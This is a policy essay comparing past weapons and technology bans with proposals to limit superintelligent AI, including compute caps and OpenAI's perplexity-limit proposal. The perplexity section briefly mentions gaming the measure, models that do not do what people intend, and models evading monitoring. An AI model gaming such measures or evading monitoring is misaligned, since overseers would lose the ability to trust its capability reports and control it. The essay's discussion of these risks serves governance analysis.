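The landmine treaty is the obvious model for a ban on autonomous weapons. After the CCW's parties failed to ban anti-personnel mines in the mid-1990s, governments that wanted a ban negotiated one separately and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several European countries have recently left because they fear Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stronger than anything the CCW is likely to produce, and it might stigmatise the weapons even for states outside it. At first, though, it would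 probably bind few of the states best able to build them, which was also a weakness of the 1907 declaration on bombing from balloons.

The CCW's consensus rule avoids that weakness, but only by giving every party a veto. The United States could have vetoed the laser protocol but saw little use for the weapon. All five permanent members of the Security Council later joined the protocol, while only some of them have joined the mine ban.

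Under the same rule, the CCW's parties have agreed on very little since. They adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions, but they have not banned another kind of weapon. *The Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), slightly overstated this record when it reported that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The laser protocol is therefore poor evidence that consensus talks can restrain a weapon that a major power wants. When the expert group finishes in 2028, Russia or the United States will be able to veto a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, however many other states support it.

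## What the bans that held had in common

The table compares eleven attempts at early restraint with a twelfth, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. "Value" means what the people able to build the technology expected to gain from it. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Stage when restrained | Value to capable actors | Clarity of the line | Means of checking | Capable actors | Legal force | Outcome |
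|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Production | Low | Clear | Wounds, hard to prove | Several armies | Treaty on use | Largely held against soldiers |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Crude prototype | Low, then high | Clear | Open to view | A few powers | Treaty on use, five years | Lapsed |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Idea | Uncertain, then high | Clear but too narrow | Open to view | A few industrial powers | Treaty on use | Collapsed in 1915 |
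| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Use | Moderate | Fairly clear | Wounds, hard to prove | Most armies | Treaty on use | Largely held in war |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Warheads and rockets in production, none in orbit | Low to moderate | Clear | Tracking, but no inspection in orbit | Two | Treaty on stationing | Held so far |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Production, after some use | Low for most, high for the Soviet Union | Depends on purpose | No inspectors | Many states | Treaty on development | Most complied, the Soviet Union cheated |
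| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototype | Low to moderate | Clear and narrow | No inspectors | At least eight states | Treaty on use and transfer | Held |
| Cloning a child | Idea | Low | Clear, but disputed for research | Clinic licences, DNA tests | A few laboratories | National laws, regional treaty | No known case |
| Heritable gene editing | Idea | Low medically, perhaps high for enhancement | Clear at pregnancy | Clinic licences | Many laboratories | National laws, regional treaty | One known breach |
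| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Laboratory demonstration | High | Clear | Funders and colleagues | A few laboratories | Voluntary | Held for months, then lifted |
| Mirror bacteria | Idea | Low | Disputed short of a living cell | Funders | None yet | Voluntary | Untested |
| Autonomous weapons | Limited use | High | Disputed | Software leaves little trace | Many states | None | No ban |

The technology's value matches the outcomes better than any other factor in the table. Its stage of development and the number of capable actors match them badly. The ban on expanding bullets largely held, even though most armies could make them, one already used them, and there were no inspections. Gas shells were only an idea in 1899 and few countries had the industry to make them, but that ban collapsed.

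### Low utility

Perhaps states ban only technologies they do not much want. Royse (1928), writing about aerial bombardment, proposed as a rule that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. The medieval crossbow fits this rule. Two popes forbade Christians to use it against each other, the second in 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of that century.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, reached a similar view from a much longer list of weapons. He names six traits that affect whether states will accept limits, starting with effectiveness: how well the weapon works, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, how far it would upset the existing order, and how notorious it is. His best example is incendiary weapons. They remain lawful against troops, despite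 long campaigns against the suffering they cause, because burning liquid can reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers where little else can.

Royse's rule has exceptions, though. In 1922 five naval powers capped their fleets of battleships, the most powerful weapons of the day, and the limits lasted 14 years. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but nine do today. Japan's rulers let firearms dwindle for about 250 years after 1607. They moved the gunsmiths to one city, paid them salaries whether or not they made guns, and ordered a few hundred small guns every other year.

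None of these states gave up an effective weapon and left itself exposed to a rival that kept one. The naval powers accepted limits together, and the system broke down when Japan refused to renew it. Many of the countries that did not build nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally, and international inspectors monitored their reactors. Japan had no foreign enemy to fear until 1853, when an American squadron arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot. Japan's coastal cannon fired shot of six to eight pounds.

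The rule therefore works better if "effective" means effective compared with the weapons a state would have left. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries had better weapons available. He adds that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The naval treaty did limit powerful states, but it limited them all at once and kept the two strongest ahead of the others.

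Explaining a ban by the weapon's low utility can be circular, because a government that has just given up a weapon has good reason to call it useless. Orders and budgets from before the ban are better evidence. The US Army's plans for its rifle-mounted laser suggest that low utility explains much of the laser ban, but less than the Pentagon's statements after the ban imply.

### Desirability and feasibility

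Scharre and Lamberth offer a fuller account. They ask first whether states find a limit desirable, which depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness. A weapon can be horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it hits civilians and soldiers alike, or because it makes war more likely. They then ask whether the limit is feasible, which depends on four things:

1. whether states agree clearly on what they are giving up;
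2. whether armed forces can actually obey the rule in war;
3. whether states can tell that others are obeying it;
4. how many states have to take part.

Scharre and Lamberth's best evidence against the idea that military usefulness alone decides whether a ban holds is poison gas. Even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. Yet most states have kept it off the battlefield since the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to both the suffering gas causes and the fear of retaliation in kind. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against powers that could retaliate.

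Submarines show why it matters whether forces can obey a rule. Treaties of the 1930s required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to ensure the crew's safety. But a submarine on the surface is easy to ram or shoot, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, which made warning them even more dangerous. Germany began both world wars broadly following such rules but soon dropped them. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A ban on submarines would at least have been possible to obey, but France and others refused one when Britain proposed it in 1921–22.

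The framework explains more cases than Royse's rule, partly because it has more parts. Scharre and Lamberth treat military value as the most important influence on desirability, but they assign no weights to the other factors. Someone who already knows how a ban turned out can nearly always find a factor that explains it. A fair test would be to use the framework to rate a proposed ban before the outcome is known, then wait for the result.

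Experts disagree about how well the ban on expanding bullets has worked. Scharre and Lamberth count it as largely successful in war, while Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law at the University of Copenhagen, cites it as proof of how fragile such law is when enforcement is weak. They differ because Scharre and Lamberth are judging compliance and Trabucco is judging enforcement. Armies have mostly obeyed the ban, although nobody could make them.

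### Stigma

Disgust changes what governments do. It helped bring Britain into the ban on expanding bullets in 1907, although this meant giving up some military advantage. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers they caught with one. No treaty required this, but Germany was protecting its own men, so the enemy's disgust mattered more than any moral objection of its own.

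Stigma is unlikely to be the main reason the bans held, because nuclear weapons are among the most feared weapons but not among the most restricted. As Watts notes, the nuclear states have repeatedly insisted that new rules of war do not cover nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using them would generally break the law of war, but it could not decide whether this was true in every case, and the states that had the weapons kept them.

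Stigma also attaches to weapons unevenly. Police may use tear gas on a crowd and expanding bullets on a gunman, while most armies may use neither in battle. Scharre and Lamberth trace some of this to inherited attitudes. Ancient Hindu texts condemned poisoned and fire-tipped arrows, and modern bans on gas and germ weapons could draw on that old dislike of poison. Stigma seems to determine whether a ban holds when a weapon is only moderately useful, but when rulers think a weapon is essential, it has mostly changed how they talk about it.

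### A line that spares what states want to keep

Most of the bans that held still allowed valuable things closely related to what they prohibited. The 1868 limit of 400 grammes allowed artillery, the laser protocol allowed dazzlers and rangefinders, and the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA did not restrict most experiments with the technique.

States bargained over such a line when they negotiated the Seabed Treaty of 1971. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment from the ocean floor, but the United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons because it relied on seabed sensors to detect submarines. The United States also resisted a Soviet proposal to open every installation to inspection, which would have exposed the sensors. It argued that a nuclear base on the seabed would be too large to hide. The final treaty forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on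 the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and leaves the parties to check compliance by their own observation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. Inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. A treaty is therefore most likely to succeed when what it bans is easy to distinguish from other things and separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo meets these conditions better than a germ laboratory does.

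A ban is also helped by a rule that is simple, or at least sounds simple. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter smaller bombs, forbids them "under any circumstances". But its definition exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy enough, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Australia made sure that the definition excluded artillery shells it already owned.

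But a clear line cannot explain success by itself. The ban on dropping bombs from balloons and the proposed ban on submarines were as clear as any in the table, and both failed. A narrow ban also tends to prohibit less of value because it exempts related useful technologies, so it is hard to tell whether narrowness or low utility explains the laser protocol's success. The failed UN treaty on cloning separates the two better. Hardly any government wanted cloned children, but the talks still collapsed over whether to exempt research on embryos.

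### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. At first this seems to count against the utility explanation, because two hostile superpowers that were already producing rockets and warheads gave up a way of attacking each other before either had used it.

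According to the Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026), the United States and the Soviet Union both tested nuclear weapons in space, and the harm from those tests helped persuade them to accept limits. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites. The 1963 test ban treaty ended such explosions, and later that year the UN General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

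Both countries could easily do without warheads stationed in space, since they already had missiles in silos and on submarines. The treaty still allowed these missiles because they only pass through space. The Soviet Union first tried to link the ban to American missiles based near its borders, then dropped the demand.

The abandoned option still had some value. FPRI's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026) describes the Soviet missile that flew part of an orbit, which the treaty did not clearly forbid, as a way to evade missile defences. The case therefore supports the revised version of Royse's rule. The superpowers gave up something of moderate value because they had good substitutes and because neither wanted to live under the other's bombs.

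For decades nobody had much reason to break the 1967 ban. In 2024 American officials alleged that Russia had spent years developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites. The diplomats in 1967 had in mind a different weapon, one that would attack cities from orbit.

The allegations centred on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. SWP (2025), a German research institute, reports a consensus that the satellite is not a live weapon, although American media have cited officials who say it carries a dummy warhead. Russia says the satellite's purpose is scientific. American analysts cited by the Taipei Times (2025) say it has appeared to be spinning out of control and might no longer work.

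Even if the dummy exists, it would not breach the treaty, which forbids placing real weapons in orbit but does not mention developing them. In April 2024, the United States and Japan tried to close this gap with a draft UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Russia vetoed it and China abstained, according to the Secure World Foundation, an American space policy group. Russia had wanted the text to cover every kind of weapon in space.

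General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, says that Russia is "thinking about" putting a nuclear weapon in orbit (Washington Examiner, *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns*, 2026). FPRI argues that American plans for Golden Dome, a missile defence with interceptors in space, give Russia more reason to do so.

Missiles and submarines are poor substitutes for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon in orbit. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable very large numbers of satellites, including many belonging to Russia's friends, while an ordinary anti-satellite missile destroys one at a time. Under Royse's rule, the ban should weaken if the value of the banned weapon has risen. So far there is no public evidence that Russia has put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

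A state may also find another way to get the same effect as a banned weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* (2026) discusses intelligence reports from December 2025 of a Russian weapon that would scatter hundreds of thousands of dense pellets through an orbit to disable many satellites at once. Such a weapon would threaten everyone in space, but it could help the nuclear ban survive by giving Russia a substitute.

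### Did the ban do it?

Trager accepts that nobody can be very sure which weapons states would have built without the Biological Weapons Convention. But he thinks they would probably have used them more, because some leaders have been willing to shock and terrorise.

Some weapons were abandoned without a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive dust to poison an area, and all gave them up. Diplomats later tried and failed to agree on a treaty against them. Had they succeeded, the treaty would now be listed as a successful early ban, even though the three countries had already given up the weapons.

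Some evidence can separate a ban's effect from other causes. A government may cancel a programme soon after a campaign or a treaty, as the Pentagon did in October 1995, or may give up more than the text requires. States outside the ban may behave differently from its members. The best evidence is whether a ban holds after the banned technology becomes more valuable, because complying then means giving up something useful. The ban on bombing from the air had failed that test by 1907, and the orbital ban is facing it now, while bans on cloning a child have never faced it.

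### The bans that nobody signed

Lists of precedents also tend to leave out failures. A search through treaties will not find the Baruch Plan, for example, because it never became one. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under the control of an international authority. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning, and cites an argument that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

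Scharre and Lamberth's summary is better than most because it includes failures. It lists more than 40 attempts at arms control, of which about a quarter failed outright, soon lapsed or later collapsed. But only one entry, on submarines, is a ban that states proposed and never brought into force, so the real failure rate must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

A clear line was not enough to make a ban hold. Most of the bans that held had one, but so did the failed proposals to ban submarines. Even a careful reader who studied only the bans that held could conclude that clear lines make bans hold.

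### Technologies that people abandoned

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop far better than the machines that nobody built. Those who do come across such a machine often assume that it could never have worked.

Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a planned Soviet computer network, and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also finds that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. He concludes that restraint is more common than rational self-interest would predict. In a later comment, he said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation.

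The motives vary. Some governments thought the technology would fail or cost too much, some were caught in bureaucratic feuds, and a few seem to have worried about the risks or their treaty promises. In one of the oddest cases, English investors avoided the mechanised sawmill for centuries, apparently because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

Maas also identifies features that made it easier for one country to stop on its own: a long and uncertain wait for any benefit, no profitable uses in the meantime, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology.

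Few of Maas's cases are bans, however. Most are decisions by one government or company to stop, so they are better evidence on whether people ever hold back than on whether rivals can bind each other. Some of the causes he gives are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries must have contributed a lot.

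The research group AI Impacts tries to avoid some of these problems by choosing cases more strictly. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for technologies that somebody expected to profit from but gave up because of harm to others. This should exclude most technologies that were simply unprofitable.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary by Rick Korzekwa, covers the first three cases:

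- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have blocked most of the research.
- Nuclear power is banned in Italy and slowed by regulation elsewhere. Korzekwa estimates that safety rules raised American construction costs tenfold.
- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until several vaccines already had approval.

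Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulation supports them. Small scientific communities seem to have particular influence early on, but they can also change their minds quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

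He also says the main weakness of the evidence is that, although the benefits to society were enormous, it is unclear who could have profited from them. A company that cooled the planet, for example, could not have charged everyone who benefited. These cases show that norms can stop something of great public value, but leave open whether norms can stop something that would make its builder rich or powerful.

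### What looks necessary

In every lasting ban in the table, the strongest of the actors able to build the technology could do without it. They had a substitute, expected little from it, or feared a rival's version more than they valued their own. They could also tolerate some cheating. Powerful actors who were not in this position stayed out, cheated or blocked the talks. The pause on recombinant DNA research is a partial exception, since scientists valued the work highly, but they gave it up only for months and their competitors also waited.

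A treaty also seems to need a boundary that the main parties accept. The negotiations on cloning failed without one, and negotiators on autonomous weapons have yet to agree on one. Restraint without a treaty can hold with less agreement, as it has so far with mirror bacteria.

A ban can last without formal inspection, as those on bullets and lasers have. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections on demand, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no party has ever used them. How much checking a ban needs probably depends on how much a party could gain by cheating. This is how Trager explains why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological ones do not, as governments thought gas more useful in battle.

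Stigma, older law to build on and a small number of capable actors all help, but some bans have held while lacking at least one of these, and others have failed despite having several. Legal force matters less than one might expect. The superpowers held back from an arms race in anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War without a treaty on the subject, while signatories have broken binding treaties in war. Acting early has helped some bans and hurt others.

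Twelve cases cannot prove much of this. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, so most combinations have never occurred. The cases are also not independent, because the same few governments took part in many of them and copied earlier texts. A small set of cases is better for ruling out general claims. One lasting ban without inspectors disproves the claim that every ban needs them, but no number of bans that required governments to give up little can show that a ban requiring them to give up a lot would last. The table has no case of a lasting ban on a technology that was highly valuable to several rivals and banned for all of them. Such a ban may be impossible, or governments may seldom have had a strong enough reason to try one.

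## How far superintelligent AI shares those conditions

Nearly everything the strongest states gave up under lasting bans was something they could do without, but few governments or technology companies think they can do without advanced AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). By comparison, the United States had spent roughly $400 million on battlefield lasers when it gave up blinding lasers.

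The $3 trillion figure overstates the demand for superintelligence because it includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, and many of the new data centres will run AI that a ban would not affect. But the same data centres could also be used to train a superintelligence, and countries as well as companies want the most capable systems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026, argues that countries have a growing stake in developing them.

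### What an uncontrollable machine is worth

Advocates of a ban reply that this demand is mistaken. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website argues that a superintelligence that kills everyone is worthless to its builder, because nobody would be left to enjoy its power.

The reply holds only if whoever builds the first superintelligence will be unable to control it. A builder with a fair chance of controlling it would have an enormous amount to gain. Because governments act on what they believe, a ban depends on their leaders believing that the builder would be unable to control it, whether or not that is true.

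Rival governments may not agree to a ban even if they accept that the danger is serious. Suppose two of them both think that a superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of obeying its builder and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. If each trusts the other to hold back, building one is a terrible bet. If each expects the other to build one anyway, holding back leaves most of the danger in place and gives the rival sole control of the machine if it obeys. The same estimate of the risk can therefore lead to either a treaty or a race. The incentive to build first would disappear only if both governments were sure that nobody could control the machine.

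OpenAI's leaders write in a post that even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But they conclude that AI needs limits that can loosen as safety methods improve, and in the same post they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

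The closest precedent is the American decision to give up biological weapons, which Nixon justified partly by their "potentially uncontrollable consequences". Concern about control has therefore helped persuade a great power to give up a weapon. But Nixon still had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and a government that gave up superintelligence would have no equivalent if a rival built one it could control.

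Existing AI is a partial substitute for superintelligent AI. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website proposes that people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and favours exemptions for medical AI under supervision. That might satisfy most customers, much as dazzlers satisfied most of the armies that gave up blinding lasers, but it would not reassure a defence ministry that suspected its rival of cheating. Judged by its value, superintelligent AI is therefore harder to ban than any technology in the table whose ban has lasted, unless nearly all the people in charge come to fear that nobody could control it.

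### Banning an outcome

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition defined by what the finished system could do. Some campaigners go further and ask for a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction. Lawyers who know how technology companies handle regulation object that such wording would be easy to evade. A company would deny that its next model belonged to the banned class, and a regulator could not prove otherwise without letting the company build it.

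Campaigners can answer that a law can be more precise than the slogan behind it. Americans who wanted an "assault weapons" ban in 1994 got a law that named particular guns, listed features such as bayonet mounts, and prohibited new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Courts could apply the law, but manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling similar rifles, while hunting rifles that were at least as powerful stayed legal. So even a precise definition can fail if what it lists has too little to do with the harm.

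AI capability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it has no good scale, meaning one on which each extra point represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same warming. Test scores are related to capability but can badly misrepresent it. OpenAI's leaders want limits on how smart AI becomes "relative to people", which would require an agreed way to measure the gap between the two.

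The Biological Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion is the nearest legal model for a ban on superintelligence written purely in terms of outcomes, since neither lists what it forbids. The ban would be even harder to apply than the criterion, because an inspector can compare a laboratory's stock of anthrax with the amount its vaccine work needs, but nobody can say how much intelligence an AI company needs for peaceful purposes.

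### Banning the inputs

The alternative is to limit what goes into an AI system. A November 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Smaller training runs could continue, some under supervision.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twenty times the proposed cap. The drafters set the cap well short of the danger because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need. Some of the scientists worried about mirror bacteria likewise want to draw the line early, at components such as the mirror ribosome. Such a rule would also prohibit a great deal of harmless work.

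A limit on computing is clear, and a developer can calculate in advance whether a planned run would break it. The 400-gramme limit in the 1868 ban on explosive bullets was also a simple number used in place of something harder to define. That limit remained meaningful because rifle bullets stayed far below it, but a given amount of computing produces more capable AI every year.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

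A third approach is to measure the model partway through its training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after meeting a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

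Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the developer's software rewards good results. Perplexity is measured after pretraining only and shows how well the model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values being better. A perplexity of four means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces of text. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

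Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors judge where the company stands. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report, says the company had measured its models on a sample of its internal source code, on which GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not capture what a model gains in the second stage of training, and developers can game it. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend.

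Four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. Their capability scores come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
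| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by the published figures, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models. It would have started to restrict the company only recently, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

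Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best such models, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could improve their models in only one way would put more effort into it.

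The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example of how to game a perplexity measure. A developer could train a capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, making its perplexity infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think auditors would catch a trick this crude but might miss subtler ones. In some cases it would be unclear what counted as a trick, for instance if a company changed how it splits text into pieces.

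Their more serious worry is that further training of the second kind might turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build still more capable systems without exceeding the limit. In that case the limit would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even an imperfect standard would provide more time and developers could amend it.

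The closest precedent here is the naval treaty of 1922, which capped battleships but not the number of heavy cruisers. The navies therefore competed in building heavy cruisers, and a second treaty capped those too in 1930. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to have a similar effect, and proposes also tracking how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of the danger but are harder to define than ship tonnage.

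A ban on AI could have a clearer line than a ban on autonomous weapons, since a limit on computing operations can be stated as a number. But the line would be harder to draw than for blinding lasers or the cloning of children, because everything people can measure about AI only indirectly tracks what they fear.

### Checking, and how a fixed limit erodes

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. Colossus 2, the largest in operation in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A site of that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The Soviet Union's biological weapons laboratories, by comparison, could pass for pharmaceutical plants.

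A photograph can show that a data center exists, but inspectors would also need to know what its chips were doing, because the same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website notes that better verification would reduce the burden of a ban, because governments could safely leave more activities legal. It also suggests building shutdown switches into AI chips, though it acknowledges that these would not solve the problem alone.

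Checking perplexity would require still more access. Companies split text differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test, but the auditors would also have to read the training programs and data. American drug companies feared for their secrets when diplomats proposed much less intrusive visits under the Biological Weapons Convention. OpenAI's decision to publish its figures is a mildly hopeful sign, though a graph reveals far less than the source code that inspectors would need to see.

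Progress in software also weakens any fixed limit on computing, because it lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI calls this gain software efficiency. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model that originally would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵, slightly more than GPT-4 took.

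Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers. Their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months. Over three years, the computing needed would fall about sixfold at the slow end of that range and about 150-fold at the fast end.

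| Computing needed halves every | Fall in one year | What a fixed cap admits after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | What once needed 6 times as much |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | What once needed 23 times as much |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | What once needed 147 times as much |

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), is far higher. It finds that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, which would be 2,197-fold over three years. That rate is probably too high for this purpose, because it covers the cost of running a model, not training one, and because cost also falls when chips get cheaper. The 2024 estimate measures the right thing but predates reasoning models. The true rate for training may well lie between the two.

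Regulators could respond by lowering the cap. To hold capability steady against a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut MIRI's limit to about 3.7 × 10²² operations after three years. Violations would then be harder for inspectors to detect, because a training run that once required a conspicuous cluster could take place in an office. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, and such a cluster can perform very roughly 2 × 10²³ operations a year. It would need about five years to reach the original cap but only about ten weeks to reach the lowered one.

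MIRI anticipated this erosion, so its proposal would also restrict research into better training methods. That would slow the erosion, since the past rates come from an industry working at full speed. But research on algorithms needs far fewer chips than training a leading model, and some of it needs only a few people and a whiteboard, so inspectors would have the same difficulty with it as with germ warfare research.

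A perplexity limit avoids part of this problem because it applies to the result of pretraining, however little compute the developer used. But it would still let unused methods accumulate. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a company broke the limit, or the limit ended, the company could quickly make up much of the lost progress. They also warn that somebody might steal the methods in the meantime.

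For now, AI is easier to check than biological weapons, at least at the scale of the largest training runs, though it will probably become harder to check. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban, but if campaigners are right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban on superintelligence would need much better verification than any ban in the table had.

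### Who would have to agree

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. A ban would therefore have to begin with the US and Chinese governments, much as the 1960s ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began with two governments. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban in this respect because their makers are spread across many countries.

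After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

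Governments have so far mainly produced declarations on AI, which do not amount to negotiating a ban. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the warnings from technology leaders demand urgent international legal efforts. Rivals can move fast once both want a treaty. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union went from disagreement to identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention in about five months, but neither was relying on biological weapons to win the Cold War.

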